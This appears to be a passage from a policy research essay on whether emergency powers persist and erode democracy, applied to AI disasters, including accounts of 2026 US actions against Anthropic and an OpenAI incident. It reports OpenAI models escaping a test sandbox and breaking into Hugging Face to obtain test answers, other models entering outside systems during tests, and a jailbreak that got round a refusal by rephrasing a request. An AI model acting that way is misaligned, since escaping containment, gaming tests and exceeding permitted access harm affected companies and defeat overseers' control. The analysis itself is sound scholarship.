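| US governors' Covid-19 powers | 2020 | Orders ended, and sixteen states cut the underlying powers |
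| TraceTogether | 2020 | Police gained access in 2021, and the government closed it in 2023 |
| COVIDSafe | 2020 | Closed in 2022 |

The nature of the danger seems to matter most. Powers against epidemics, hurricanes and riots generally ended, while powers against terrorism generally lasted. Everybody can see when infections fall, so an official who lifts the restrictions takes only a modest risk. The best evidence that the danger matters comes from France, which used the same law for some of its emergencies. It ended its emergencies over riots and Covid-19 cleanly but kept powers from its emergency over terrorism. Britain's identity cards are a partial exception, because officials found reasons to keep them for years after the war had plainly ended.

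Emergency powers are also more likely to end if the public can feel them. Lockdowns affected nearly everyone, as did British constables who asked for papers. Secret collection of phone records also affected many people, but they didn't know about it until Snowden's disclosure, when the decline of section 215 began. France's house arrests and searches fell mainly on Muslims, a minority with little political weight. Airport security is a counterexample, because governments have mostly kept it since 2001 even though millions of travellers feel the burden. Travellers have put up with it, but they also believe that the threat remains.

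Whether agencies find a power useful is a third factor, though its effect is less certain. Nobody fought very hard to keep COVIDSafe or, by 2020, section 215, both of which had produced little. The intelligence agencies have fought hard to keep section 702. But Britain abolished identity cards even though the police and dozens of agencies found them useful.

Expiry dates don't reliably separate the emergency powers that ended from those that lasted. France's emergency powers, section 702 and the American national emergencies all had expiry dates, and all lasted. An expiry date forces a decision about renewal, and the outcome depends on who makes it. A president can renew an emergency alone, so presidents almost always do. Congress has to agree on a text, which it failed to do in 2020 and 2026.

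These patterns come from eight cases, most of them included because they are famous. Nobody has listed every emergency power that governments took in the past century and checked which ones survive. As the sceptics point out, powers that lapsed are easy to miss, so the cases probably overstate how often powers last. Missing powers that remain secret would have the opposite effect. Nearly all the cases also come from rich democracies with working courts, so they may be a poor guide to fragile states.

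The table also has too few cases to show why counterterrorism powers last. Terrorism is a danger with no visible end, and governments fight it largely in secret, through permanent agencies, with measures that fall mostly on minorities. Any of these features could explain why the powers last, and the table is consistent with each explanation.

An AI disaster might not closely resemble either group. If an AI system caused a great many deaths through an engineered disease, the outbreak would end as epidemics do, but the threat of another would remain. Judging by these cases, governments would probably relax the quarantine but keep monitoring AI, because the monitoring would share most of the features of counterterrorism powers.

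The probability of persistence also depends on whether the claim is about a typical power or about at least one of many. Suppose a government takes ten new powers after a disaster and each has an independent 10% chance of lasting. Any given power would very likely lapse, but the chance that at least one would last is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That chance would be lower if the powers tended to lapse or survive together. The 30% probability of persistence in the five-step example may be too high for a typical emergency power, but it looks too low for the claim that some important power over AI would still be in force ten years after an attack, given that the United States and France both kept some of the powers they took against terrorism.

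## Do states of emergency cause democratic decline?

France declared a state of emergency in November 2015, kept some of the powers after it ended, and remained a democracy. Turkey declared one in July 2016, and by the time the emergency ended, the country had a new constitutional system that concentrated power in its president. Political scientists have studied how often democratic decline follows emergency rule and whether the emergency causes it.

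### How strong the link is

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) provides the main statistical evidence. It covers sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and finds that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney measured decline using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute in Gothenburg that combines the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. The data contained 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). A few were sudden, such as military coups, but in most, elected leaders gradually removed the limits on their own power. Lührmann and Rooney matched these cases with records of declared emergencies from two other sources, and allowed for other influences on democracy, including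 economic development and inequality.

In an earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the figure was 59%. Both versions cover sixty democracies over the same years, and neither abstract explains the change, so it presumably came from revised data or a different statistical model. The interpretation also became bolder. In 2019 Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, a possible symptom of a democracy's illness that might also make the illness worse. A year later they dropped the comparison and wrote that emergencies "might inspire democratic decline". But the larger figure isn't stronger evidence of causation, and the fever comparison still seems to better describe what such data can show.

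Both figures are relative, so their importance depends on how often democracies decline anyway. Sixty countries over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years. If all 54 declines happened in those countries, the rate was at least 2% a year. It was probably higher, perhaps 3% or 4%, because many of the countries were democracies for only part of the period. A 75% increase on a 3% baseline gives 5.25%, or about two extra declines for every hundred democracies that spend a year under emergency rule. The 2019 figure would give 4.8%.

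The risk adds up if emergency rule continues. At these rates, a democracy would have a 24% chance of decline over five years under a state of emergency, compared with 14% over five years without one.

Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. This is weak evidence that emergencies make a decline more likely to end in collapse, because most declines end that way. According to the University of Gothenburg's *More and more democracies are creeping towards dictatorships*, 60 of the 75 democracies that have ever gone through such a decline (80%) became dictatorships.

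These figures provide a rough check on the 20% chance of entrenchment in the five-step example. They imply that five years of emergency rule would end in collapse about 20% of the time (24% × 86%). But about 11% of democracies would collapse over five years without an emergency (14% × 80%), so emergency rule could account for at most nine of the 20 percentage points.

### Could something else explain it?

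Even those nine points may overstate the effect of emergencies. A leader who wants more power may declare an emergency to get it, in which case his ambition causes both the emergency and the decline. In Venezuela, one of Lührmann and Rooney's examples, President Hugo Chávez and his constitutional assembly declared a "legislative emergency" in 1999 that allowed them to rewrite the constitution. Unstable countries also have more riots and insurgencies, which lead to more emergencies, and their democracies are more likely to fail with or without an emergency.

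Differences between countries could account for the whole 75%. Suppose emergencies have no effect on democracy, and one democracy in five is shaky. Shaky democracies have an 8% chance of decline each year and spend 40% of their time under an emergency. Steady democracies have a 2% chance of decline and spend 10% of their time under an emergency. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 country-years.

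| Democracies | Years under an emergency | Declines in those years | Other years | Declines in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky | 80 | 6.4 | 120 | 9.6 |
| Steady | 80 | 1.6 | 720 | 14.4 |
| All | 160 | 8 | 840 | 24 |

Democracies decline in 5% of emergency years and about 2.9% of other years. The first rate is 75% higher, even though emergencies caused none of the decline. Controlling for development and inequality would remove some of this bias, since poor and unequal democracies tend to be less stable. It would remove little of the bias from leaders' intentions, which are much harder to measure.

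Some of the link may also come from how democracy is measured. Experts who rate a country's democracy know when its leader has declared an emergency and restricted protests, and they may lower its score for that reason alone, even if life returns to normal a year later. Lührmann and Rooney reduce this problem by counting only substantial declines.

Emergencies appear to harm human rights less in democracies than in autocracies. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 study by Neumayer, which found that autocracies violated human rights significantly more during emergencies, while democracies showed no substantial increase.

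### Emergencies that no leader chose

Natural disasters make a better test, because their timing doesn't depend on whether a leader wants more power. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* compared emergencies with different causes in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found a link between democratic decline and emergencies declared over man-made events within the country, but no link for those declared over natural disasters.

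If emergency powers alone were enough to damage democracy, emergencies declared after floods and earthquakes should lead to decline too. Peltz's result therefore suggests that much depends on the kind of crisis and on what leaders want from it. The result doesn't rule out harm from emergency powers, because flood emergencies are usually short and local, and they seldom give the police new powers over political opponents. Riots and insurgencies may also harm democracy directly.

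Peltz found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and with opposition parties able to investigate the government. The design of the emergency provisions also mattered. Healthy democracies tend to have good courts, strong oppositions and careful laws together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Covid-19 was a far larger natural disaster, and it led nearly every government to take emergency measures at about the same time. Early in the pandemic, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline.

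V-Dem's researchers then tracked how 144 governments behaved. Edgell and colleagues describe the seven kinds of violation they counted:

- discrimination
- breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, such as freedom from torture
- violence by police or soldiers enforcing the rules
- measures with no time limit
- sidelining the legislature
- official disinformation about the virus
- restrictions on the media

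Kolvani, Pillai and colleagues (2020) tracked violations of democratic standards in governments' responses to Covid-19 between March and December 2020. They did not count ordinary lockdowns or postponed elections as violations, yet only 14 countries had none. Ninety countries committed major violations of media freedom, 51 took measures with no time limit, and 29 severely weakened the legislature's ability to hold the executive to account. The study put 32 countries, ten of them democracies, in its worst category overall. More than half of all democracies committed only minor violations or none.

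The violations don't appear to have saved lives. Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's overall score and its reported Covid-19 deaths, after allowing for its population's age and health and its health care spending. Countries that restricted the media did report fewer deaths, but the researchers suspect that their governments were concealing some. In Posner and Vermeule's terms, many governments were well short of the security-liberty frontier, because they took away freedoms and apparently gained no safety in return.

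Most of the democratic decline feared during the COVID-19 pandemic did not happen, at least in the first two years. Violations eased in 55 countries during 2020 and worsened in 14. *COVID-19 and democratic resilience* reports that by the second quarter of 2021, 83 countries had minor violations or none, up from 48 a year earlier, and that courts and parliaments in many democracies had forced governments to weaken their measures. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that no democracy postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 without agreeing on a new date.

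Hellmeier, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *State of the world 2020*, judged that the pandemic's direct effect on liberal democracy in 2020 was limited, but warned that the longer-term effects could be worse. Kongdecha (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, traced the decline that did occur that year to causes that predated the virus. According to International IDEA's *Taking Stock of Global Democratic Trends Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, more than two-thirds of the democracies that took disproportionate, illegal, indefinite or unnecessary measures were already weak or in decline.

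Democracy has continued to decline since then. According to SweDev's (2026) summary of V-Dem's latest annual report, nearly three-quarters of the world's population lived under autocratic rule at the end of 2025. But the decline began before 2020, so its continuation is poor evidence that pandemic emergencies caused it.

An AI disaster could resemble either of Peltz's categories. If a model escaped from a laboratory by accident, a leader would have few domestic enemies to blame, and the politics might be like those of an epidemic. If an extremist group used a model to kill people, the politics would be much more like those of terrorism.

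### From terrorism to democratic decline

Aziz Huq, the law professor who criticized Posner and Vermeule's case for deference, describes three ways terrorism might lead to democratic decline. He offers them as hypotheses supported by examples because he thinks the cases of decline are too few, and their causes too many, for a conclusive statistical test.

Emergency powers are the most familiar way a crisis can lead to democratic decline. In February 1933 a fire destroyed the German parliament building, and the next day President Hindenburg suspended key articles of the constitution, which enabled the Nazis to seize power. But Huq considers this the least promising of his three explanations. The Nazis already intended to suppress their opponents, and some evidence suggests that they started the fire themselves. Like the sceptics, he thinks a leader determined to end democracy doesn't need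 a real threat.

Huq puts more weight on changes to the state's security institutions. After an attack, a government might let an agency conduct surveillance without a judge's approval or a record of its reasons. The agency could then collect damaging information about opposition politicians as easily as it watched terrorists. Huq argues that officials see attacks as opportunities to make such changes. When American law enforcement agencies failed to win guaranteed access to encrypted devices, a senior intelligence lawyer privately advised colleagues to wait for an attack or crime in which encryption had demonstrably hindered the authorities.

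Other scholars object that technology, rather than terrorism, explains the growth of surveillance. Huq agrees that technology matters but replies that decisions made after an attack determine which powers agencies get and who supervises them. His reply seems right for AI too. Better tools for monitoring people will exist whether or not there is a disaster, but decisions made after one could determine whether a judge has to approve their use.

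The other explanation Huq takes seriously is populism. He argues that fear of terrorism increases hostility to immigrants and helps leaders who claim to be the only true representatives of the people and therefore treat any opposition as illegitimate. He acknowledges that economic grievances also fuel populism, but cites research on European parties in which security fears independently predicted populist support. It is unclear whom voters would turn against after an AI disaster, but they might blame technology companies or a foreign country whose model was involved.

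If Huq is right, a count of declared emergencies is a poor measure of the harm that crises do. Lührmann and Rooney's figure may exaggerate the effect of the declaration itself, for the reasons already given. It would also leave out the harm done by a surveillance agency that a frightened legislature created through ordinary law, or by a populist who won an election three years after an attack.

### How emergency rule speeds up a decline

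*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, looks for this wider kind of harm by comparing South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Each country had been democratic for at least fifteen years before its democracy declined. The institute's *Summary* distinguishes formal emergency powers from other powers that work in much the same way, and from language that presents ordinary political aims as urgent necessities.

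Venezuela's legislature passed a temporary law in 2000 that handed much of its lawmaking power to Chávez, who used it to issue 49 decrees. In India, Narendra Modi's government has issued so many presidential orders that the study calls the result undeclared rule by decree. Hungary's government relied more on formal emergency powers. It rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions early in its time in office, and from 2015 it ruled under successive emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. The emergencies often gave it powers unrelated to the crisis.

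Dagan and Benvenisty chose five countries where democracy had declined, so their study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. They accept that many democracies come through emergencies unharmed and that democracy can collapse without one. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that emergency rule speeds up a decline that a leader has already begun. Hungary fits this claim well because its government had spent five years weakening the courts and the media before the first of those emergencies.

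### Turkey and South Korea

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and about 250 people died. Within a week, Erdoğan declared an emergency, which let him issue decrees with the force of law. Parliament extended it seven times. According to the Good Authority article, the government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. It also removed elected local officials, mainly in Kurdish areas.

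Turkey held a referendum in April 2017 on replacing its parliamentary system with a powerful presidency, while the emergency was still in force and political activity was restricted. The emergency ended in July 2018, but by then the new system allowed Erdoğan to govern by decree without a state of emergency.

Huq doubts that the coup attempt was decisive, because Erdoğan had carried out smaller purges before it. The Israel Democracy Institute also describes a long decline, but regards the emergency as pivotal. The referendum result supports the institute's view, because only 51% voted for the new system and it might well have failed if its opponents had been able to campaign freely. Erdoğan's rule is still not fully entrenched, since opposition candidates have won mayoral elections in Istanbul and Ankara.

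South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. His commanders banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly and the election commission. Members of the public rushed to the assembly, and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, some of whom hesitated. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 legislators had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The legislature impeached him later that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

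Erdoğan began in a much stronger position than Yoon. His emergency followed a violent attack that all the main parties had condemned, and his party had a majority in parliament. Yoon could point only to a political deadlock, his opponents controlled the legislature, and 18 members of his own party voted to lift martial law. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift it if a simple majority of legislators demands it, whereas an American president can veto a congressional resolution to end a national emergency.

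Erdoğan had also had much longer to prepare than Yoon, who had been in office for two and a half years. Erdoğan's party had been placing loyalists in the police, the prosecution service and the civil service since the early 2000s, and it also purged the judges during the emergency. South Korea's courts remained independent enough to remove Yoon.

El Salvador's experience suggests that control of the legislature is especially important. President Nayib Bukele declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022, and the legislature, where his party holds nearly all the seats, has repeatedly extended it. The Recursive, an online news outlet, contrasts these extensions with South Korea's quick reversal.

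South Korea's vote also depended on legislators getting past the soldiers in time. If the troops had obeyed promptly, or if Yoon had had machines that carried out his orders without delay, the legislature might not have met.

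## Who gains control of AI after an incident: governments or companies

The presidents of Turkey and South Korea already commanded soldiers and police when they declared their emergencies. A government that wanted to control AI after a disaster would start from a weaker position, because private companies own the leading models and employ most of the people who understand them. It might take control from the companies, or come to depend on them and let them write the rules.

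No AI disaster has yet tested whether governments or companies would gain control of AI afterward. The closest cases came in the summer of 2026, when the US government forced one company's newest models offline and, a month later, another company's models broke into an outside firm's systems.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including separate AI systems that blocked requests that might help a cyberattacker.

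Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to either of two models without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities,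 so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

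### Plausible law, murky facts

Congress had passed no law for switching off AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the department's likely reasoning in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

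Rozenshtein found this legal framework plausible on its face, but its reach depends on what counts as the export. The best candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Customers never receive the weights, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers, so export controls on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. Dangerous answers from the model might also count, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain cyberattack tools. Using the model over the internet is the weakest candidate, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)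 calls the attempt to control mere use unprecedented.

To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would therefore have needed to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws, and later reported that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the Amazon research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. According to an article for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems, and the researchers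 got round this by asking it to "fix this code".

On this evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. But the company ran those tests and chose that expert, and outsiders could not check the government's side because Lutnick had given no reasons. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent him twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the process Congress requires before it controls an emerging technology.

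Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. It also reports that Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued. Anthropic's choice made commercial sense, but as a result the company with the most at stake never asked a judge to review the government's interpretation of the law.

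### What outlasted the order

Although the controls lasted only eighteen days, the government gained commitments from Anthropic that may last longer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Sobhan mentions no end date for any of these terms. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

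Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, staff to help them, and computing power for their research. Other developers had learned that a letter could take a product off the market within hours. In late June OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. It released the models generally on July 9.

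The review of new models was officially voluntary. President Trump's June 2 executive order invited developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary when the government can impose last-minute export controls on a company that stays out. In Higgs's terms, the scope of government grew while its scale hardly changed.

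This looks like a small ratchet, but the jailbreak was probably not its main cause. In early May, the White House was already preparing to act as a gatekeeper for new models because they had become so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic also wanted the government to have more power. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The jailbreak changed how the government took control, and perhaps how fast, more than the direction of policy.

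No one declared an emergency either. The department acted under an ordinary 2018 statute that let it bypass some of the normal checks, as an emergency power would.

### A break-in by OpenAI's models

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI found no sign that the models had any aim beyond the test.

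The government responded much more mildly than in June. The president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress introduced bills, including one that would let the government order a model shut down. OpenAI itself deactivated the unreleased prototype involved in the incident.

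The government responded less strictly to the July break-in than to the Fable 5 jailbreak, even though the break-in compromised a real company and nobody has shown that the jailbreak hurt anyone. The reason may be legal, since export controls suit a product that foreigners can use, and an internal prototype has no foreign customers. It may also be political, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The political one is more worrying, because using a shutdown power against companies they dislike could help officials stay in office.

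OpenAI also controlled most of the information about the incident. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to check its account, and Hugging Face published its own reconstruction of the attack. In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of Congress asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and answer questions about the timeline by August 24. OpenAI replied on August 31 without the logs, and a second letter from Casar's office called the response insufficient. By then, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported that the company had earlier hints of trouble. Outside investigators made OpenAI's account more credible, but OpenAI had agreed to their involvement, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

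### Self-regulation by agreement

Between June and August the White House turned its improvised reviews into a formal framework, which it kept secret. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Companies sent back edits, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and officials then presented the final version at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. Companies have since been working largely from memory. The final version had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though the Hugging Face break-in had just shown why one might be useful.

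Advocates organized by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote to Trump in September asking him to publish the framework. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) warned in a letter that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could cut off American ones without notice.

More incidents came to light over the summer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control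 that it calls for:

1. Controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

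The accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

The accord led to a new White House task force on AI. The task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 the companies agreed with it to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and it set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord.

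So far, the accord has left most of the control with the companies, which run the first two layers themselves and choose the auditors for the third. Under the ratchet theory, the task force might still acquire real powers later, as earlier crisis agencies did.

### How companies could gain

Companies can gain influence because governments need their expertise. In June the evidence for the government's order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it. The case shows how a company could use the state against a competitor, since officials acted within days on a technical claim that they might have struggled to check alone. There is no sign that Amazon was trying to do this, and as an investor it stood to lose from the shutdown.

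Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Officials lack such a scale, and this one could have prevented the argument over Fable 5. But companies would then have largely defined which dangers are serious, and therefore when the government should step in.

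Strict rules can also favour large companies. Suppose testing, audits and security cost every developer $30 million a year. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 30% and might leave the market. If only three or four developers remained, the government would depend on them more, though it would also have fewer companies to watch.

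The evidence from 2026 for this effect is mixed. The companies that commented on the White House framework were among the largest, but the framework exempts models that anyone can download, which smaller developers often produce or build on. The June order hurt one leading company, and the Gillibrand letter reports that a Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the order. Strict, unpredictable American rules may help foreign competitors more than large American companies.

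At present, it is mostly companies that monitor the use of AI, which gives them information about the people using it. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to detect jailbreaks. After the June order, it changed its privacy policy to allow collection of users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey a similar order without blocking all users. It has also promised to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse. Each step has a good security reason, but together they give a private company a record of what people ask an AI system and perhaps of their nationality, and a regular channel for passing some of what it learns to the state.

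Telephone companies had a similar role after September 11, 2001. Under Bush's warrantless wiretapping programme, AT&T and other companies gave the NSA access to communications and calling records. Qwest reportedly refused to hand over its customers' calling records because it doubted the request was legal. When the programme became public, customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies. The 2008 law that created section 702 also protected the companies from those lawsuits, and the courts dismissed the cases. When Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, it left the records with the companies and let the agency search them with a court's approval.

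The telephone companies gained legal immunity and a permanent role in surveillance, but little power over the government. Qwest's refusal protected its own customers but did not stop the programme, because larger companies had agreed to help. AI companies might bargain harder, because an agency that used AI to analyse communications would probably depend on a developer for the model. Telephone companies only carried the calls, and agencies had their own analysts to study them.

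### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. According to CEPA's article, the government had reserved the label for foreign adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company. The government used its power as a customer to punish a company for limiting what the state could do with AI, and it did so when no disaster had happened.

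Courts have divided over whether Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was legal. HSF Kramer's later *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which was based on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

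That argument also appears in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Just Security quotes. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this, since a supplier that could switch off its systems during a war would have enormous power over it. But a company that can cut off its models is also one of the few outsiders able to refuse if a government uses them against its own citizens. Just Security notes that one week after the memorandum, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were already relying on Mythos to protect critical systems.

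Competition among suppliers gives the state more leverage. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon can replace one that refuses, much as the NSA could manage without Qwest. If the market shrank to one or two frontier developers, the government would find a refusal much harder to work around and would be under more pressure to grant any favours those companies wanted in return.

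### China's emergency planning

The Chinese state already had much of the control that American officials were improvising in 2026. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI that could sway public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". The review can therefore screen out politically unwelcome models as well as unsafe ones.

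China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 added AI security to the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. A national standards committee then issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of users' inputs and the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security. They want regulators to do more about catastrophes.

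China did all this without an AI disaster, but planning is a normal part of Chinese disaster management, and it is not surprising that a government that plans for earthquakes also plans for a danger its own advisers take seriously. A disaster would probably change less in China than in the United States, because the ruling party already has strong control over companies and faces no competitive national election. Countries where voters still have political power to lose are the most informative cases for studying the risk of entrenchment.

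### Reading small incidents

None of these incidents killed anyone, so the accord may be a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe. A company whose model had caused thousands of deaths would have trouble persuading the public that it could regulate itself. Officials who took two popular models offline over a disputed jailbreak would probably go much further after an attack. They would also need the companies' engineers more than ever, perhaps including those who had built the model responsible.

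The lack of new legislation is also weak evidence. If each minor incident had an independent 20% chance of leading Congress to enact a lasting new power, four incidents would still produce none about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The American cases also occurred under the same president, who had an unusual grievance against one company, so another administration might have treated Anthropic and OpenAI more alike.

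The cases are better evidence of what kind of power each side has. When the US government chose to act, it could force a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to comply within hours, and the company then accepted lasting commitments to get its product back. But the government understood the models less well, and it let the companies help write the rules and investigate their own accidents. Both sides could gain power at the same time. After June, officials had more influence over releases and the largest developers had a say in a secret framework, while the public could not see what the government required or whether the companies were complying.

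It is not yet known whether this arrangement will last. By December 2026, only five months had passed since Lutnick lifted the controls, while it took years to settle what would happen to section 215 and France's emergency powers. A better test will come if a later president inherits Anthropic's commitments and has to decide whether to keep them, or sends a similar letter to a company that has criticized the government.

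## Would AI make emergency rule hard to reverse?

Control of AI by a government or a few companies after a disaster can do permanent harm only if nobody can take it away from them later. In the five-step example, the chance that nobody could was an illustrative 10%. The real chance can't be estimated from history, because no past dictatorship had advanced AI. But political scientists know a good deal about how dictatorships end, and AI would affect some of those endings much more than others.

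### How authoritarian rule has ended

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them. Popular uprisings removed 11%, and another 10% gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 7%, and foreign intervention removed 5%. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left office under their own regime's rules. Coups often replace one dictator with another, so their share of removals overstates how often they end authoritarian rule.

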